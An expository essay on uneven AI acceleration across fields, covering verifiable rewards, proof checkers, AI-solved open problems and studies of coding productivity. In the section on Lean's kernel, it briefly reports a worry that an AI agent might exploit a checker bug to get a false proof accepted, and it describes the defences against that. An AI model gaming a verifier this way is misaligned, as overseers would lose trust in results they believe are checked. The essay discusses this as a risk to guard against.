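# Uneven AI acceleration: mathematics and natural science versus the study of society

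## What it means for AI to speed up a field, and why checking matters

Researchers in many fields now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, mostly large language models, which are programs trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. The results differ a good deal between fields. In mathematics, models have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Programmers leave much of their coding to them, and biologists, using more specialised AI systems, can start from a predicted protein structure instead of spending months determining one in the laboratory. Economists, historians and philosophers use the same language models, but it is harder to say what their fields have gained.

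A common explanation is that AI speeds up a field to the extent that people can easily check its answers, so it speeds up mathematics and software more than the study of society. A second claim, which builds on the first, is that people who learn how to build things faster than they learn how those things affect them end up with technology they cannot govern well. This worry is older than language models. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), which presents an economic model of advanced AI, opens with Isaac Asimov's remark that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". The two claims need separate evidence, because economists might gain less from AI than mathematicians do and still learn what they need in time.

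### Output and settled results

AI can speed up a field by increasing its output, such as papers, code, drafts and candidate materials, or by increasing its settled results, the findings checked well enough for others to build on or act on. AI raises output almost anywhere, since a model drafts a paper on trade policy about as quickly as one on topology. Producing settled results also requires someone or something to check the work.

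*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes how a model can produce a literature review or a data analysis within moments, while a researcher checking it may have to read the original sources, reproduce the numbers, ask another expert or run an experiment. Checking takes just as long when the work turns out to be sound. The length of an answer is a poor guide to the effort of checking it, since two lines can contain an assumption that takes days to examine.

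*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct it. A small increase in the work of checking a paper is therefore multiplied across all its readers. Mathematicians can avoid much of this repetition with a computer-checked proof, because later readers need only confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. No comparable check exists for an essay on the causes of a war.

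### What a verifier does in training

A verifier is anything that can show whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker (a program that tests every step of a formally written proof), a suite of software tests, a laboratory assay, a later event or an expert. Verification cost is the time and money needed to find out whether one answer is right. A low verification cost helps both when a company trains a model and when a researcher uses it.

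Checking helps in training through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a small coding task might be to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers.

1. The developers store the task with twenty tests that the model does not see. Each test pairs an input with its correct output, for example the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the answer 2.5.
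2. The model writes sixteen programs. Chance plays a part in how it picks each word or symbol, so the programs differ.
3. A separate computer runs every program on the twenty tests. A program that passes them all scores 1 and any other scores 0. Suppose four pass.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25. The four good programs stand 0.75 above it and the twelve bad ones 0.25 below. In proportion to those differences, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) so that programs like the four become more likely and programs like the twelve less so.
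5. The system clears away the programs and moves to another task. When it comes back to medians, more of the sixteen should pass.

No one reads this code, so the developers can run the loop millions of times and pay only for the computing. A score from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. In a review of 2025 excerpted by Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that training on such rewards had become the new major stage in building a language model, and that models trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations.

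The loop can fail in two ways that also matter outside programming. First, if all sixteen programs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring each program on the share of tests it passes. Second, the tests can be poor. If the twenty lists all have an odd number of entries, a program that mishandles even-length lists gets full marks, and training reinforces the mistake. For work that has no automatic check, developers can have another model score the answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, but this method has its own difficulties.

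### Wei's law and Karpathy's version of it

Two short essays from 2025 turned this mechanism into a general prediction. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei starts from the observation that solving a task and checking the answer can differ greatly in difficulty. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population. Wei's law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. Once somebody has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, each further check takes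 almost no effort.

Karpathy reaches a similar rule in *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether a programmer could specify its rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether a machine can score attempts at the job, because a model can then practise it. Skill at other tasks has to come from weaker sources, either imitation of human examples or lucky carryover from training on something else.

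Together, the essays give five properties of a checkable task. It is objective, meaning that informed people agree on what a good answer is. The check is fast, taking seconds, and can be run on very many answers. The task is repeatable, so the model can start again from the same position and a given answer gets a dependable score. The score is also graded, so better answers score higher. The median function has all five properties. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is at best a weakly objective question, and nobody can reset a labour market and try again.

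Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems researchers use to compare models, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also remarks that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because if researchers mostly build benchmarks for checkable tasks, progress on other tasks could go unseen.

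More recent tests measure open-ended tasks directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added judgment-heavy tasks to its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Both findings fit Wei's law. Both also depend on human judges, who are slow and expensive, so evidence about open-ended work will probably always be thinner than evidence about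 proofs and code.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have quickly passed expert level on bounded, well-specified tasks, while people keep a shrinking advantage in long projects and new kinds of problem. How long the gap between fields lasts depends largely on whether practice on proofs and programs also improves a model's judgment, which Karpathy treats as something to hope for. If it does, the fields whose results can't be checked are only some way behind.

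### What a verifier does in use

Easy checking also helps after training, because a researcher can generate many candidate answers and discard the wrong ones. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system, as a clever form of guess-and-check. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size, and a computer can score any proposed arrangement immediately.

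Suppose each candidate answer takes time g to generate and v to check, and a fraction p of candidates are right. Finding a right answer then takes (g + v)/p on average. AI pushes g towards zero, which leaves v/p. If one candidate in a hundred is right and each check takes a second, finding a right answer takes under two minutes of checking. If each check takes an expert two days of reading, it takes 200 working days, and the researcher would do better to think harder about fewer candidates.

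Errors in the check matter just as much. Suppose again that one answer in a hundred is right, and that the verifier passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones pass, so about five in six of the answers that pass are wrong. A rough check that works well for a few human drafts may therefore fail badly on a large number of machine-made ones.

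*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having a second model check answers helps more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on tasks such as factual recall, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Catalini and colleagues also warn that two models may share the same blind spots, in which case their agreement creates false confidence.

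### From proof checker to expert opinion

The verifiers on which different fields rely form a rough scale of cost. The times below are orders of magnitude for a single answer.

| Verifier | A question it can settle | Time per answer | Fields that lean on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Does every step of this formal proof follow? | Seconds to minutes | Mathematics |
| Test suite | Does this program give the right outputs on the stored cases? | Seconds to hours | Software |
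| Laboratory | Does this protein bind to its target? | Days to months | Biology, materials science |
| Later event | Did unemployment rise by the stated date? | Weeks to years | Forecasting, parts of economics |
| Expert opinion | Is this a sound reading of the treaty? | Hours to weeks, and experts may still disagree | History, ethics, much policy analysis |

Expert opinion comes last, although an expert often answers sooner than events do, because another equally good expert may disagree and further reading may not settle the matter. Checks also differ widely within rows. In materials science, a check can require a long fabrication cycle and specialised equipment, which, as *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) notes, also makes it hard for other laboratories to repeat the work.

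No field fits entirely in one row. A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. An economist can rerun a colleague's code in minutes, but whether the comparison in that code isolates a cause is a matter for argument. A historian can check a machine's transcription of a letter against an expert's, but deciding what the writer meant is a different task. Catalini and colleagues accordingly place the boundary of automation between measurable and unmeasurable work, regardless of the prestige or difficulty of either. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) adds that a theorem, a causal analysis and a security claim each need a different kind of human checker, so spare capacity in one area does little for another.

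### The bottleneck formula

A field with a mixture of tasks gains less than its fastest task would suggest, and a formula from computer engineering puts a number on how much less. Let a research project take one unit of time. AI makes a share s of the work go k times faster, so that share now takes s/k, and the remaining 1 − s takes as long as before. Hence

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 argument about adding processors to a computer. Suppose AI makes part of a project k times faster, and let k be 10. If that part is 95% of the work, the project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of its old time, a speed-up of about 6.9. If it is 60%, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its old time, a speed-up of about 2.2. When k rises to 100, the first project's speed-up reaches 16.8, but the second's reaches only about 2.5, its limit, because even infinitely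 fast AI leaves the other 40% of the work untouched. Better models therefore widen the gap between the two projects even though both use the same tool. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design with an assumed share of 20%, and finds that making that part twenty times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235.

The formula treats s as fixed, but in research it can change. AI may speed up the checking as well, or researchers may check early drafts while the model writes later ones, and either would increase the speed-up. The remaining work can also grow. In the 60% project, suppose checking the extra drafts increases the remaining work by half, from 0.4 to 0.6. The speed-up then drops from 2.2 to about 1.5. If the remaining work grows to more than 2.35 times its original size, the project takes longer than it did without AI.

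Checking is only part of the slow share of the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how both verifiability and novelty affect AI-assisted work. In that model, easy checking reduces the human effort per task, but effort still grows in proportion to the size of the job as long as any part of the job is new. People can also act to reduce the slow share. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and argue that the useful next question is how to make drug testing faster.

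### Other explanations for the same pattern

Differences in training data, rather than easier checking, could explain why mathematics and software are ahead. The amount of data alone does not explain it, because historians should then have gained more than the people who write formal proofs. The internet holds vast amounts of history, politics and moral argument as well as computer code, but rather little mathematics in the formal languages that proof checkers read. The kind of data may matter more. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that some mental functions, including social reasoning and inference to the best explanation, shape what people do but are hard to reconstruct from behaviour alone. A published history, for example, records its author's conclusions but little of the judgment that produced them. If they are right, richer data could close the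 gap without any new verifier.

Differences in spending may also explain the uneven gains. AI companies sell coding tools and use them in their own research, so they have reasons to spend heavily on coding that do not apply to ethics. If spending explains the difference, a comparable effort in economics or law should bring comparable gains. The effects of spending and checking are hard to separate in practice because labs get more for their money where a verifier already exists.

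The last is how readily researchers adopt the tools. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than the models' abilities do, and a discipline with cautious journals and few programmers may simply be slower to adopt AI. But adoption also depends partly on how much work it takes to check results. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, were mostly ones whose results a person can check in seconds. The best test is therefore in fields where researchers already use AI heavily but answers still take a lot of work to check. If settled results increase there along with output, checking matters less than Wei and Karpathy suppose.

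## Mathematics: solved problems and machine-checked proofs

If AI speeds up research most where results are easy to check, mathematicians should have gained more than anyone. They have gained a great deal, mostly in 2026. It is less clear how often AI systems fail at open problems, and how much a proof is worth when nobody understands it.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Most of the AI results below use Lean, a proof assistant that combines a proof checker with a language for writing formal proofs. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* (2022) that Lean translates a proof down to the basic axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows. For example, Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

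1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The claim becomes: if m = r + r and n = s + s, then some t exists with m + n = t + t.
2. The author writes a proof. It proposes r + s as the value of t and cites the rules for reordering a sum, which turn (r + r) + (s + s) into (r + s) + (r + s).
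3. Lean fills in the small steps that the author skipped and produces a full record, in which each step names a rule and the things to which it applies.
4. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, goes through the record. It confirms that every rule applies and that the last step gives exactly the statement from step 1. If the author had proposed r + r as the value of t, Lean would have rejected the proof.

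Lean checks proofs of harder theorems in the same way, with theorems it has already accepted serving as extra rules. The reader does not have to trust the author. This matters when the author is a language model, which can write wrong arguments that sound right.

The reader still has to trust the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel, and that some users began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual defence is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

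A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0, and the claim that n − 1 is smaller than n for every natural number n is false. If someone makes a similar mistake when formalizing a famous conjecture, a model can refute the formal statement in one line without resolving the conjecture. An author could also add the desired conclusion as a new axiom and "prove" it from there, so the Lean community's checklist, *Did you prove it?*, includes checking that a proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is new or important.

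### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a silver medal. One of them, AlphaProof, had trained on a verifiable reward by writing proofs in Lean and learning from those that Lean accepted. A year later, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

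Unlike contest problems, open problems have no known answers. Many of the first ones that AI solved came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions before he died in 1996. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023 and worked out the most sensible reading of the ambiguous ones. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price took to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. Their next claim held up. On 4 January 2026, they had a proof of Problem 728 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and another AI tool certified that its logic was sound.

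The first result that mathematicians considered historically significant came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model's counterexample used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

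On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results from an early version of its Astra model, each resolving or substantially advancing a long-standing problem. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's statement that the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed to find all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 a problem. Willison (2026) read the figure as $2,000 for each problem and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

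Progress then sped up. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a known bound on a related problem. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

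The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes lie below a number x, and if the hypothesis is true, that estimate is off by at most roughly the square root of x. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version, with an error of at most roughly x^(7/8), as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math*. For x = 10^16, the October result allows an error of about 10^14, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10^8.

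On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account, in which he steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean.

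The proof is too long for a human referee to read in a working life, but the computer checks took about a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the exported proof. The formal statement had to be checked separately. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

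### How many problems have fallen

The broadest count of AI's effect comes from djbinder, who in December 2026 ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the preceding six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

This ranking is useful because no AI company chose the problems. However, it favours old problems with well-known names, because authors cite those in passing to explain why their own work matters. It therefore measures fame better than depth, and famous problems attract more effort. The count also includes results that people reached with heavy help from AI, so it measures how fast the field is moving, not what models can do alone. Even so, a jump from at most four a year to 32 in half a year is far too large for the choice of ranking to explain.

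AI models are mostly proving general statements rather than finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, nearly the same share. A common suspicion had been that AI mainly finds counterexamples, because refuting a conjecture takes only one, and a model can look for it by trial and error. Several early successes were of this kind, including the unit distance result and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists two more from the end of that month.

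### The attempts that failed

An announcement that a model solved ten problems is hard to interpret without knowing how many it tried. The mathematician Terence Tao complained of this in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes him and addresses the problem by testing AI systems on a fixed set of problems. Bloom picked 68 interesting and difficult problems from the 652 still open on his website, and five systems each had a budget of $300 per problem. A system scored only if it settled the problem in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

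The research group Epoch AI tests a wider range of mathematics with its *FrontierMath* open-problems benchmark, which contains 50 unsolved problems whose proposed solutions can be checked by a program. One problem was to build a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody knew how to build one, but a computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited a solution to AI after a team of three people and Claude reported one.

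| Trial | Problems tried | Solved | Told by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind on Erdős problems, January 2026 | 700 | 4, plus 9 whose forgotten solutions it found in old papers | Quanta Magazine |
| Google DeepMind on Erdős problems, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | Quanta Magazine |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| All AI systems on Epoch AI's open problems, August 2026 | 50 | 3 | Understanding AI, a newsletter |
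| OpenAI's October 2026 release | About 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them in full | Leech and colleagues |

Epoch AI's score depends partly on how it credits solutions. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved while directing AI and would probably not have solved without it. Several problems now have that label, and Epoch AI suggests counting them as AI solutions when a study needs a simple split between human and AI. It has also removed problems whose checking programs might have missed a correct answer, so people still have to maintain the automatic checks.

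In every row, most attempts failed. The shares are not directly comparable because the problems differed in difficulty and the companies used different amounts of computing. The famous problems in djbinder's top 100 probably received far more than $300 of effort each, which would help explain why almost a third of them were solved. Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per solved problem. If GPT-6 Astra used its full budget on all 68 Erdős problems, it spent $20,400, or about $10,000 for each one it solved. OpenAI's August figure of $200 a problem included only the successes.

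A failure rate above 90% does little harm here because a computer can reject wrong answers before anyone reads them, but this protection is incomplete. Only 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a full Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Some results also depend on others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other new results from the release and fails if either is wrong.

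AI systems succeed much more often on the smaller questions that come up in everyday research. In October, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most twelve pages, and 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The best system solved nine for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, with no extra software around it, solved seven for $36.

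### Checking the old proofs

AI agents also speed up the checking of proofs that people wrote, which used to be very slow. Mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, but *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that nobody had a machine-checked version until 2005.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A month later the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000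 pages across many papers. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents directed by its staff completed the computer-checked proof in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

In the bottleneck formula, these projects move part of the checking from the slow share of the work to the fast share. People still have to read the formal statement, which takes more effort for some theorems than for others. Fermat's statement fits on one line, but the classification has to define eighteen infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and an error in any definition would change the theorem.

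### Whether a proof that nobody understands is enough

Alpöge did not publish a readable version of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians do not yet know why the hypothesis is true, only that it is. He tried to produce a readable version, but the draft passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

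Many mathematicians see limited value in a proof that no one can follow, because it gives them only the answer. Saunders (2026), in *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a letter arguing that AI labs are optimising for the wrong thing. The argument for their view is that mathematicians want a proof mainly for its ideas, which help with the next problem. Number theorists cared about Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s largely because they could build on his methods, and few had any use for the theorem itself.

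On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's October solutions. He found the paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) sketches a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but progress stalls anyway. Litt presents this as a future to avoid, not a prediction.

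An AI-produced answer is useful in itself. Many theorems begin with the words "assume the Riemann hypothesis", and these now hold without the assumption. People can also work out the ideas behind a proof afterwards. When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, nine mathematicians published a companion paper with a streamlined human version of the argument. Bloom and three others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have also worked through the x^(7/8) result, and that one of them called the implications "staggering".

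AI proofs often use familiar ideas, which should make them easier to understand. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* observed in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques without inventing new theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems.

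These replies show that people can understand an AI proof if they put in the work. I expect they would do so for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the replies don't show that they would do it for hundreds of proofs a month. Bloom describes a growing pile of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Quanta Magazine singled out the x^(7/8) proof because experts had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs.

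The time needed to understand a proof also limits how much AI can speed up a mathematician's work. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates that AI makes its author about 50% more productive, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. By the bottleneck formula, a speed-up of 1.5 means that AI has taken over about a third of the work, if it does that third instantly. The rest includes choosing what to prove, making the argument clear and understanding it.

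Good enough AI explanations would shorten that remaining work, but no equivalent of a proof checker exists for explanations. First Proof's experts gave a third of the best system's answers a negative average score for their writing. Grading at most 50 answers for correctness, clarity and citations took 30 reviewers a two-day meeting, or more than one person-day per answer.

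## Software: code output and finished products

Several large studies from 2026 show that developers who use AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software. Programmers can test code almost as fast as mathematicians can check a formal proof, so fast checking alone is not enough for AI to speed up finished software as much as it speeds up coding.

### What tests can check

A test suite checks whether a program does what somebody specified. Suppose an online shop wants its password-reset links to expire after an hour. One test opens a link after 59 minutes and passes if the link works, and another opens a link after 61 minutes and passes if it gets an error. A coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs programs with little supervision) can rewrite its code until both tests pass.

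Code that passes its tests may still be bad. Customers may have wanted to log in without a password, which no test can reveal. The agent may have copied the one-hour limit into five files, so whoever changes it later has to find all five. The code may also generate links in a predictable pattern, which would let a thief guess a stranger's link. A programmer can write a test for this, but only after somebody has thought of the problem. A test suite covers only the cases that people put in it, unlike a proof, which covers every case of its theorem.

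This is why programmers also read each other's code. A developer saves changes in small steps called commits, then bundles them into a pull request, a proposal to add them to the team's shared code. A colleague reviews the pull request, may ask for corrections, and merges it. Later the team packages the merged code into a release, a numbered version that people can install.

### How much more code developers produce

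*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

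Not all of that rise came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months, they estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with coworkers who had not yet started using AI, gave gains of 14% and 18%, with wide margins of error. These methods probably understate the gain because it grew with practice. Output was about 12% higher when a developer started using AI and close to double after nine months.

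The developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using one of two coding agents in the second week of January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never adopted either agent to predict what the adopters would otherwise have produced. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a range of 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear decline. These engineers already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from that assistant. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding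 tools, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

### The slowdown of 2025

Neither company assigned the tools at random. Keen or productive developers may have been more likely to use them, which could explain part of the gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three earlier trials covering 4,867 developers, in which companies gave a random subset an early assistant that suggested code as they typed. Developers given the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

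The best-known trial found instead that AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers were working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025. The slowdown fits He and colleagues' finding that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant.

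Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that the results were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore left out tasks on which AI helps most.

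The data had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers abandoned tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR's raw estimates were that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new developers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers a larger speed-up likely, which makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

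Even a clean trial would measure only time. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the developer, the team or its leadership. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A developer who uses AI to build a small dashboard in an hour instead of a week seems to have saved a week, but if nobody would have spent a week on the dashboard, it wasn't worth a week of work.

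### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains through each stage of production. Using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, they compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

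| Stage | Output relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. What matters in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code C and human effort H count equally, the output of a stage is

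output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with both inputs at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to only 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for this example, but the ceiling exists for any weights, and the loss recurs at every stage.

Counting releases could understate progress if each release now contains more. Demirer and colleagues also measured use in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. The data also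 leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

### Code review as the bottleneck

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines company software. Its data cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as commits, meetings and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopting firm with the change at firms that had not yet adopted.

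After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Finished output did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting the tasks and projects that teams marked as complete in their planning software, where a task counts as complete only once its code is in use. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. They also found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain.

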